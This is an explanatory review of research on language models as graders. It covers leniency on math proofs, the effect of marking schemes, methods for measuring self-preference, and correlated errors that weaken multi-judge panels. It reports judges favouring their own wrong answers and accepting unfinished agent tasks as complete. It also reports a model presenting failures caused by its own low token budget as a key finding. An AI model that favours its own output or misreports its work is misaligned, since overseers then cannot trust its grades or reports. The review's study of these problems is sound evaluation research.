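Two studies from 2025 separate the effect of giving a judge a reference solution from that of giving it a marking scheme. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Five people with strong competition experience graded the proofs from 0 to 7. When more than one of them graded the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

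Six judges then graded the proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows how many points higher the judges' scores were than the experts', on average. Negative numbers mean the judge was harsher.

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
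| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

The marking scheme reduced leniency much more than the reference did. With both, all six judges gave higher scores than with the scheme alone, which brought o3 almost level with the experts but left the other five too generous. The average size of the errors followed a similar pattern, falling for o3 from 1.68 points with neither to 0.96 with both. For GPT-4o it fell from 3.00 with neither to 1.83 with the scheme alone, but only to 2.20 with both.

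The leniency depended on the quality of the proof. Without the extra material, o3 over-scored the weakest proofs, those with 0 to 2 points, by 1.7 points on average. It gave the best proofs, those with 5 to 7 points, 0.8 points less than it did with the material. Because o3 had compressed the scale, subtracting a fixed amount from every grade would have made its grades for good proofs worse. A marking scheme shows the judge how far an incomplete proof has got, which is hard to estimate without knowing the remaining steps.

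Part of the gain may come from the judge using the same criteria as the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the marking schemes, and the experts consulted them when grading. When the judge received a newly generated scheme for the same problem, its scores moved further from the experts'. A good scheme would probably help less than the table suggests if the judge were compared with experts who hadn't used it.

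#### Telling the judge to be strict

Ma and colleagues also varied the instructions. The flexible version allowed other valid routes to earn the same points, and the strict version penalised any departure from the scheme.

| Judge | Average error, flexible | Average error, strict | Ranking agreement, flexible | Ranking agreement, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
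| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Strict instructions lowered all three judges' scores. This made the two lenient judges more accurate, though still somewhat lenient, but o3 had not been lenient, and its average score fell from almost equal to the experts' to 0.30 below. Ranking agreement with the experts (Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two graders put the proofs for a problem in the same order) fell for all three.

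#### Grading in stages

Grading in stages can help some judges. In one procedure, the judge first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its main errors, then used that list to assign a score. This cut o4-mini's average error from 1.37 to 1.25 points but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Asking a judge to reflect on its first grade before giving a final verdict helped neither model much.

The best system, ProofGrader, was simpler. It runs o3 five times with a reference solution, a marking scheme and flexible instructions, and takes the median. Its average error was 0.93 points. It was also tested on choosing the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Experts gave its choices an average score of 4.14, compared with 2.48 when o3 only labelled proofs correct or incorrect and 4.62 when experts chose. Much of the gap between 2.48 and 4.14 probably comes from the labels, because they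 don't distinguish between proofs marked correct.

ProofGrader still gave some proofs too much credit and others too little, at similar rates. It was too lenient with proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme but relied on a false central claim, and it sometimes treated a fatal error as a missing explanation. It was too harsh when it penalised an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, counted one flaw twice or demanded trivial justifications.

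Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, found a larger benefit from staged grading, but their stages also gave the judge new information. Their judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. It graded 385 proofs from the 2025 US and international olympiads, from which the researchers removed most of those with a score of 0, and 90 proofs of older problems that had been candidates for the international one. The full procedure has five steps:

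1. Group the available reference solutions by method.
2. Find the group closest to the proof being graded.
3. Break that reference solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Distribute seven points among them to make a marking scheme.
5. Look for errors and contradictions with the reference, and assign a score.

| Procedure | Average error, 2025 olympiads | Average error, older problems |
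|---|---|---|
| One call, no reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Matched reference, no marking scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| All five steps | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| All five steps, points for milestones reached | 1.26 | 1.20 |

The single call was less accurate than giving every proof the average score, which would have given errors of about 1.87 and 1.68 points. Its scores still correlated with the human scores at 0.67 and 0.60. It almost never gave less than 3, even to proofs that deserved 0, but it gave the best proofs the highest scores. As in Ma and colleagues' study, the reference helped only a little until the judge also had a marking scheme. Averaging repeated runs of the single call gave no consistent improvement, so the gain didn't come simply from using more computation.

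Most of the improvement was in partial credit. Mahdavi and colleagues found that even the single call separated complete proofs from incomplete ones fairly well, so someone who needs only a pass or a fail may gain less from the five steps than the table suggests. The judges in QEDBench were much worse at this, despite having marking schemes. The proofs they graded came from university courses instead of competitions, and many of the flawed ones had only small gaps, which may have made the pass mark harder to apply.

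### Judges released in 2026

Newer judges with a reference solution pass fewer flawed proofs, but most are still lenient. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested five judges on IMO-GradingBench, Luong and colleagues' set of 1,000 graded olympiad proofs. Each judge received the problem, the proof, a reference solution and general grading criteria, but no marking scheme for the problem. It had to give 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The error rates below are derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

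| Judge | Proofs graded | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000 | 10% | 19% | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | 18% | 11% | 2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1,000 | 28% | 5% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 17% | 7% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 20% | 5% | 2.4 |

The cheaper models in the first three rows differ greatly in leniency but hardly at all in sensitivity. Gemma agreed with the experts' pass or fail verdicts least often, on 80.1% of proofs. But its scores had a slightly higher rank correlation with the experts' than the other two models' scores did, which supports the idea that its main problem is a low pass mark. A higher one would probably remove much of its leniency. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is too strict and fails nearly one in five sound proofs.

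Claude Opus 4.7 passed 25 of 143 flawed proofs and failed 4 of 57 sound ones. Overall, it passed 39% of the sample, while the experts passed 28.5%. The restricted scale may account for some of these errors. Experts could give a proof 4 or 5 points, which is a fail, but a judge that agreed had to give either 1 or 6. Grayzel ran the two more expensive judges only once, on 200 proofs, so the small differences between them and the others may be due to chance.

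These false-pass rates are well below the 38% to 75% in QEDBench, but the two studies differ too much to credit newer models with the whole improvement. Grayzel's judges had a reference solution and graded olympiad problems rather than university ones. The reference matters most for the cheap models. Grayzel found them about as accurate as the expensive ones on pass/fail decisions, and contrasts this with *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), where cheap judges without a reference were about 10% less accurate than the best models.

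Leniency also remains common outside mathematics. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided whether an agent had completed a task on a computer. Most accepted nearly all the successes but also many of the failures, while a smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, was stricter and rejected more of the successes. Accepting an unfinished task as complete accounted for two-thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's errors. *OSReward* suggests explicitly asking the judge to verify completion, but leaves testing this to future work. The instruction might help if judges overlook a missing step because nobody told them to look for it, but it would help less if the screenshots or logs don't show whether the agent finished.

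## Self-preference: favouring one's own output

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour an output because the judge produced it. It can change how the competing models rank, because only one of them gets the extra credit. A judge that is equally lenient towards every model raises all their scores but usually doesn't change their ranking.

The simplest way to measure self-preference is to count how often a judge picks its own output over another model's. This count can mislead because a strong model's answers are often better than a weak model's, and a fair judge would pick them too. Suppose a model and another model answer the same maths problems, and the first then judges each pair of answers. On 200 of the problems, exactly one of the two answers is right.

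| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the rival's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer right, rival's wrong | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| Own answer wrong, rival's right | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The judge picks its own answer 93% of the time, which is only slightly too often, since a perfect judge would pick it 90% of the time.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge picks its own answer and is right to, from harmful self-preference, where its own answer is the worse one. Call the four cells of the table $a$ and $b$ (top row) and $c$ and $d$ (bottom row). Their two measures are

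$$L = \frac{a}{a+c}, \qquad H = \frac{c}{c+d}$$

$L$ is the share of the judge's votes for itself that were deserved, here 170 of 186, or 91%. $H$ is how often it votes for itself when it shouldn't, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The denominators differ, so a judge can score high on both.

It is tempting to subtract the share of votes the judge deserved from the share it gave itself:

$$\frac{a+c}{N} - \frac{a+b}{N} = \frac{c-b}{N}$$

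With $N = 200$, this gives 3%. But undeserved wins ($c$) and unrecognised merit ($b$) offset each other. If the judge had overlooked 16 of its right answers instead of 10, the difference would be zero, although the judge would still have given itself 16 undeserved wins. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) work through a version of this decomposition in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* and conclude that $H$ is the part to study.

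### Judging one's own checkable answers

Chen and colleagues used tasks where software can check the answer: 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and a set of Python exercises (MBPP+). Their 11 judges were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge named a different winner each time.

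Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 on maths, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on code. Stronger models also chose their own output more often, and this preference was mostly justified. For Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, $L$ was between 81% and 97% on the three sets.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic. In the example above, a judge that always voted for itself without reading the answers would have an $L$ of 90% and would be right on 90% of the pairs, because it is the better solver. Qwen2.5-72B came close to this in the real data when it judged its own MATH500 answers against Mistral 7B's. It gave the right verdict on 98.8% of the pairs, but it voted for itself whenever Mistral was right and Qwen was wrong. The correlations therefore don't show that good solvers are good at checking. To test that, the judge should grade pairs in which neither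 answer is its own.

Harmful self-preference looks worse in stronger models. On MMLU, $H$ was 30% for Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model, and peaked at 76% for Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH500, it reached 86% for Qwen2.5-72B. Chen and colleagues see a safety problem in models that grow more confident in their own answers even when those answers are wrong.

The 86% is fragile, though, because it averages results against seven rivals with equal weight, and some of those results come from only a handful of problems. Qwen voted for its own wrong answer 100% of the time against five of the rivals, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. But a model this strong is rarely wrong where a weak rival is right. Its accuracy against Mistral 7B was 98.8%, so Mistral can have been right where Qwen was wrong on at most six of the 500 problems. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment, they averaged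 the probability of each vote over 20 problems and got 54% for the same judge.

### The judge may simply be unsure

A deeper problem with $H$ is that it can mistake guessing for harmful self-preference. Only cases where the judge got the question wrong count towards $H$, and judges grade much less reliably on questions they can't answer, as Krumdick and colleagues found with finance questions. A judge that guessed between the two answers would vote for its own wrong one half the time, even if authorship had no effect on its vote.

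Roytburg and colleagues deal with this by swapping the author. The judge sees the same question and the same right answer from the rival, but another model's wrong answer replaces its own. Write $s_{\text{own}}(x)$ for the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer on question $x$, and $s_{\text{other}}(x)$ for the probability that it votes for the other model's wrong answer. Suppose that the judge votes for any wrong answer to this question with probability $u$, because the question is hard for it, and that its own authorship adds $\beta$. Then

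$$s_{\text{own}}(x) - s_{\text{other}}(x) = (u + \beta) - u = \beta$$

and the difficulty of the question drops out. If the judge in the first example, with its $H$ of 80%, also voted for other models' wrong answers 70% of the time, its self-preference would be 10 points. The researchers average this difference over all the questions the judge got wrong and use a paired t-test to check whether it is reliably above zero.

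When the control was applied to four earlier experiments, with 16 judges, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons, 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

The second figure is easy to misread. It matches the plain average of the percentage drops for 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding an experiment on news summaries. Some of those drops are larger than 100%, because the judge voted for its own wrong answers less often than for other models'. Counting each of these as 100% would lower the average to about 85%. More importantly, the average combines judges that have no self-preference with judges that have a lot of it.

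| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths (MATH500) | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths (MATH500) | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge (MMLU) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
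| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-ended requests | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 | 2,038 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

Some judges still show self-preference after the control, and in a few it is large. In the Qwen2.5 family, it also still grows with model size. On MMLU, the difference rises steadily from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model, and on open-ended requests it goes from about zero in the smallest models to 11.9 points at 32B. But a judge's self-preference can vary by task. Llama 3.3 70B showed the largest difference of any judge on MMLU and none on maths.

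The control also changes which judges look worst, so someone choosing a judge by its uncontrolled rate could pick the one that most favours its own output. On the Python exercises, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest uncontrolled rates of the 11 judges (25.8%), but the highest self-preference (10.3 points) once Roytburg and colleagues subtracted its votes for other models' faulty code.

#### How good the control is

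The method assumes that the two worse answers are equally bad. This is fairly safe for a maths problem with one right answer, though one wrong answer can still be more plausible than another. It is less safe for summaries, where "worse" means only that GPT-5 preferred some third text to both. The summaries that replaced GPT-4's came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and could have been better than GPT-4's and still have lost to the third text. The −17.8 in the table is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 was biased against itself, or even that it was neutral.

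Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching in several ways. Judges that won more often also had replacements that won more often (correlation 0.85), and leaving out replacements from the judge's own developer changed little.

They also offer a second argument for the uncertainty explanation, based on entropy, which measures how evenly a judge's votes are split:

$$H_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

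Entropy is 1 when the judge votes 50–50 and 0 when it is certain. Entropy when judging its own wrong answers correlated at 0.85 with entropy when judging other models' wrong answers. The researchers infer from this that narcissism probably doesn't drive the uncertainty. This argument is weaker than the control, because entropy is the same for $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.7$. A judge that gave 30% of its vote to other models' wrong answers and 70% to its own would have the same entropy in both cases, despite strongly favouring its own.

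#### The same wrong answer with different reasoning

A judge can also vote for its own wrong answer without favouring its own output, because it repeats the mistake it made when solving the problem. If it answered 152 then and still gets 152 when judging, it votes for any response that gives 152, whoever wrote it.

A stricter version of the control can rule this out. Roytburg and colleagues kept only the replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed. This version is also the closest to grading reasoning traces. Three of the 11 judges still clearly preferred their own text: Llama 3.3 70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9, with standard errors of about 2.5 points. The other eight judges' preferences for their own text were close to zero or negative.

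Three of the larger judges favoured their own reasoning over another model's when both led to the same mistake. I'd treat the sizes of these preferences as approximate, since the averages in this check don't exactly match those in the main analysis.

### Does reasoning first help?

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges did much better when they reasoned step by step first than when they answered immediately. On MATH500, $H$ fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 34% to 21% for Llama 3.3 70B. Models trained to reason at length did better still, with an $H$ of 35% for the version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. This last comparison is loose because the retrained model judged its own new answers, so both the judge and the mistakes had changed.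 The gains on MMLU were smaller, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a fact the judge doesn't know.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control and called the evidence limited and inconsistent. The table shows the controlled difference in percentage points.

| Judge | Maths, immediate | Maths, reasoning | MMLU, immediate | MMLU, reasoning | Code, immediate | Code, reasoning |
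|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 | −12.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 18.9 | 10.3 | −4.8 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

These figures look better for reasoning than the researchers' summary of them. The difference fell in 11 of the 15 comparisons, including all five on MMLU, where the researchers describe a rise. The uncontrolled rates of four judges did rise on MMLU, but the judges' votes for other models' wrong answers rose by more. On maths, however, where reasoning should help most, self-preference rose sharply for two of the Qwen models.

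None of these comparisons is closely matched. For Qwen2.5-14B on maths, the immediate verdicts cover 28 wrong answers and the reasoned verdicts cover 122, so the difference between −2.8 and 18.4 may be partly due to different problems.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Reasoning could make a judge better at spotting wrong answers whoever wrote them, which would lower $H$, as Chen and colleagues found, without changing the controlled difference. The drop in $H$ matters to someone who only wants fewer wrong verdicts. But the choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement, because the two studies also report different uncontrolled rates. For Qwen2.5-7B on maths, reasoning cut the rate by 38 points in one study and by 3 points (from 49.7% to 46.6%) in the other. Until someone runs both conditions on the same set of wrong answers, the safest reading is that reasoning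 usually makes judges more accurate, but it is unclear whether it makes them more impartial.

### Measuring it without an answer key

Most tasks that people ask judges to grade have no answer that software can check. Researchers have tried several substitutes for such an answer, and all of them need an independent estimate of quality.

One way to judge whether a model was wrong to prefer its own response is to use a panel of neutral models. In an experiment that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 voted on which of two responses was better, and their majority vote served as the right answer. Pairs of these models agreed with a kappa of only 0.60 to 0.68, so a fair share of the "wrong" votes that models cast for their own responses were probably cases where reasonable graders could disagree.

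A regression can use scores instead of votes. *Play Favorites* (2025) defines self-bias as systematically scoring one's own outputs above equally good outputs from other models, where an independent judge, such as a person, decides what is equally good. In its simplest form, such a model could be

$$\text{score}_{J,i} = \alpha_J + \lambda\, q_i + \gamma_J\,\text{own}_{J,i} + \varepsilon_{J,i}$$

where $q_i$ is the independent score of output $i$, and $\text{own}_{J,i}$ is 1 if judge $J$ wrote it and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_J$ absorbs general leniency, which leaves $\gamma_J$ as the bonus for being the author. Roytburg and colleagues object that the method in *Play Favorites* doesn't separate harmful from legitimate self-preference, so its practical impact is unclear. A bonus of half a point does no damage to a ranking when the judge's output would have won anyway.

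Another way to test for self-preference is to remove quality differences by pairing only responses that several reference models score almost equally. An unbiased judge should then pick its own response about half the time, and the test needs no human labels. Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models this way. More capable models weren't less biased and were sometimes more biased, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). This agrees with the pattern in the Qwen2.5 family, on a much wider range of models.

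A weakness of all three methods is that they can count a general preference for a style as self-preference. If training has led a model to write terse proofs and rate them highly, it will favour terse proofs as a judge, including its own. Measured against an independent grader who prefers another style, this will look like self-preference. Whether it counts as bias is partly a matter of definition, but it needs a different remedy. Hiding the author won't help, but stating more clearly what makes a good proof might.

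Another check is a crossed design, in which every judge grades every model's output. Suppose a judge scores its own proofs 0.10 above the experts' grades and other models' proofs 0.06 above. The extra 0.04 could be self-preference, or the judge's proofs could contain errors that any judge would miss. If other judges also over-score those proofs by 0.04 more than they over-score other proofs, the second explanation is enough. Gonzalez and colleagues used a crossed design for their university proofs, but only Gemini 3 Pro was both judge and author. The other overlaps are between models from the same family, such as Claude Opus 4.5 grading Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the design is better suited to detecting family preference.

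#### One output at a time

Chen and colleagues studied only choices between two outputs, and they note that scoring outputs one at a time could give different results. By the same logic, self-preference in a judge that grades single traces against a marking scheme can be measured as its false-pass rate on its own flawed traces minus its false-pass rate on other models' flawed traces for the same problems.

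Suppose these rates are 45% and 38%. If 40% of each model's traces are flawed, the seven-point gap adds 2.8 points to the judge's own apparent pass rate, enough to swap two closely matched models on a leaderboard. The gap is also hard to detect. With 100 flawed traces in each group, its standard error is about seven points, as large as the gap itself. With 1,000 in each, the standard error is about two points. Many of the strong-judge results above use fewer than 100 items.

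A marking scheme might reduce self-preference because it replaces an overall impression with specific requirements, but some requirements still leave room for it. A judge can treat "divides top and bottom by a common factor" as nearly a yes-or-no question, but "justifies the key step" depends on how much justification the judge thinks the step needs, and its own proofs presumably contain about that much.

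### Why a judge might favour its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, they had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 score news summaries from 1 to 5 and asked the models which summaries they had written. To compare judges, they divided the score a judge gave another source's summary by the sum of that score and the score it gave its own. A result below 0.5 meant the judge preferred its own summary. For example, if GPT-4 gave Claude 2's summary 2.0 and its own 3.0, the result was 2/(2+3) = 0.4.

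"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" describes training models to become better or worse at recognising their own summaries. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries with over 90% accuracy, and self-preference rose and fell roughly in line with recognition. Because the training changed recognition directly, this is stronger evidence that recognition causes self-preference than a correlation across existing models would be. But the training could also have changed which summaries the models favour in other ways. The measure also ignores which summary was better, so it can't separate a legitimate preference for a better summary from a harmful bias.

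Recognition isn't necessary, either. A language model writes by choosing words it considers probable, so its own text is, almost by construction, text it finds probable. If a judge gives better grades to text that looks familiar in this sense, it will favour its own output without identifying the author at all. Perplexity is the usual measure of familiarity. For a text of $T$ words or word parts,

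$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each word after reading the ones before it. Lower values mean more familiar text. Chen and colleagues list familiarity with a style of writing as one possible mechanism, alongside side effects of the training that makes models helpful and safe.

The explanations make different predictions. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should also favour another model's text when that text has low perplexity for the judge. If recognition is the cause, it should do so only when it mistakes the text for its own. If the judge is agreeing with its earlier answer, rewording the text should make no difference, because the answer stays the same.

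#### Disguising the author

Experiments with rewording give partial support to the first two explanations. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) alters the surface of a text, for example by replacing words with synonyms, so that the judge no longer recognises its own style. Judges' decisions changed in response and became more accurate. Not every kind of alteration helped, which Feng attributes to how poorly understood models' recognition of their own text is.

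Greater accuracy after rewording fits both the recognition and familiarity explanations, since synonyms disrupt both. Roytburg and colleagues' control also raises doubt about how much self-preference there was to correct. When they reproduced this experiment on reading-comprehension questions, two of the three judges voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models' wrong answers (by 6.5 and 7.6 points). Only Llama 4 Scout favoured itself, by 6.5 points.

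Paraphrasing a proof can repair a faulty step or break a sound one without anyone noticing, so that the judge grades a different argument. It would be safer to replace words only in the connecting prose and leave every formula untouched, though the judge might still recognise the style.

#### Telling the judge who wrote it

Attaching a name to the text instead tests what the judge associates with the author. Tapwal and colleagues' small judges, described earlier, often changed their verdicts when the labels changed, but neither label named the judge itself.

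*Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* has a model review Python snippets, each either clean or buggy and tagged with the name of the coding agent that supposedly wrote it. Only the tag changes between versions. The reviewer must either merge the code or send it for testing, and each choice has a downside.

Because the code is identical, any consistent change in the decisions comes from the tag, but that change is not necessarily a bias. If one agent does write buggier code, a careful reviewer who can't settle the matter by reading should test that agent's code more often. The tag becomes clearly harmful when it outweighs what is visible in the code, for example when a reviewer merges a snippet with an obvious bug because a trusted name is attached. Either way, a judge grading a trace rarely needs to know who wrote it, so the name can be left out, although this doesn't remove the effect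 of style.

### Current models and human work

Nearly all the judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six newer models on tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard the group expects of its employees. A model that falls short of that standard might also fail to notice the shortfall when acting as a judge, and so prefer its own output to better human work.

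A model could favour its own output simply because it grades by the same standards it used to produce it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which models had to design a graphic in Epoch's style from many examples. Claude Fable 5.1 put far too much information in its chart, while the human designer's was clean and simple. If a model's standard for a good chart includes that much information, it will make a crowded chart and then prefer the crowded one as a judge. In another task, GPT-6 Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. It would probably have defended the same conclusion if asked to grade it.

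Roytburg and colleagues' control would also apply here. Suppose Fable preferred its own crowded chart to the human designer's. If it also preferred another model's crowded chart to the designer's, the problem would be its judgement of charts or a general liking for models' output. If it preferred only its own, the problem would be self-preference. For someone deciding whether to let a model choose between its own work and an employee's, the outcome would be equally bad either way, but giving the decision to a different model would help only if the problem were self-preference.

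## Whether a second judge is an independent check

Someone who suspects a judge of favouring its own output can give the grading to a different model, or have several models vote. Either helps only if the new judges catch errors that the old one misses.

Two judges make independent errors if, among flawed traces, knowing that one judge passed a trace tells us nothing about whether the other did:

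$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ pass} \mid \text{flawed}) = P(A \text{ passes} \mid \text{flawed}) \times P(B \text{ passes} \mid \text{flawed})$$

A second judge is an independent check only if its errors are independent of the first judge's, both in passing flawed traces and in failing sound ones. Flawed traces have to be examined separately because two good judges agree on most traces just by being right, so their overall agreement shows little about their errors. Suppose two judges each pass 120 of 300 flawed traces. If their errors are independent, both should pass about 48 of the same traces. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both will pass the same 120.

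Judges from different developers may still not be independent. The developers may train on much of the same text or on one another's outputs, and any reader can easily miss a subtle error.

### Three judges and a vote

Take three copies of the example judge from the first section, each of which passes 40% of flawed traces and fails 2% of sound ones. If their errors are independent, a majority passes a flawed trace with probability

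$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$$

If a trace needs all three votes to pass, a flawed one gets through with probability $0.4^3 = 0.064$, but a sound one fails with probability $1 - 0.98^3 = 0.059$.

| Rule | False-pass rate, independent errors | False-fail rate, independent errors | False-pass rate, shared errors | False-fail rate, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40% | 2% | 40% | 2% |
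| Two of three must pass the trace | 35.2% | 0.1% | 40% | 2% |
| All three must pass the trace | 6.4% | 5.9% | 40% | 2% |

Even in the best case, a majority vote does little to reduce leniency. Requiring unanimity reduces it much more, but only if the judges' errors are independent. If the judges share all their errors, the panel is no better than one judge under either rule.

A majority vote can also make leniency worse. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority gets more reliable as voters are added, provided that they vote independently and each is right more than half the time. Lenient judges can be wrong more than half the time on flawed work even when their overall accuracy is high. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the flawed university proofs in QEDBench. A majority vote of three independent judges with that rate would pass 84%.

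Judges with nothing in common can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose half of the flawed traces contain a subtle error that each judge misses 70% of the time, and the other half contain an obvious one that each misses 10% of the time. Each judge then passes 40% of the flawed traces. If three judges err independently within each half, all three pass 17.2% of the flawed traces, compared with 6.4% if their errors were independent across all flawed traces. A majority vote passes 40.6%, slightly more than a single judge.

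### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong option. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models and usually more options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. The comparison with random choice somewhat overstates how closely the models' errors are linked, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and people answering independently would choose them too.

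On the first leaderboard, having the same developer explained little of the agreement between models. It added 2 percentage points, while a pair of models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than an average pair. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer and a shared architecture together added about 14 points, while the same difference in accuracy added only 5. Models from different developers can also give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

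Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group, using a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that adjusts for both models' accuracy. They warn that this similarity could undermine juries of models, and that people may rely on such juries more as errors get harder for humans to find.

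Both papers tested models from early 2025 or before, but later work still finds shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

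These models were answering questions rather than grading, but the results probably carry over to grading at least in part, because a judge that would make a mistake itself is more likely to accept it in another model's trace. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a simple judge that marks an answer right whenever it matches its own. This judge overrates weaker models, because some of their wrong answers match its own. It underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong whenever it got the question wrong itself.

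### Judges that grade the same items

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) directly measured how much judges' verdicts overlap. Nine judges from seven model families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This task resembles checking one step of an argument, although it used everyday sentences. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

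To express the overlap as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more equally correlated judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

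Choosing judges from different families didn't help. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60, and judges from the same family were on average only slightly more alike than judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.9 votes. Asking the judges to reason first also lowered the figure to 1.9, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

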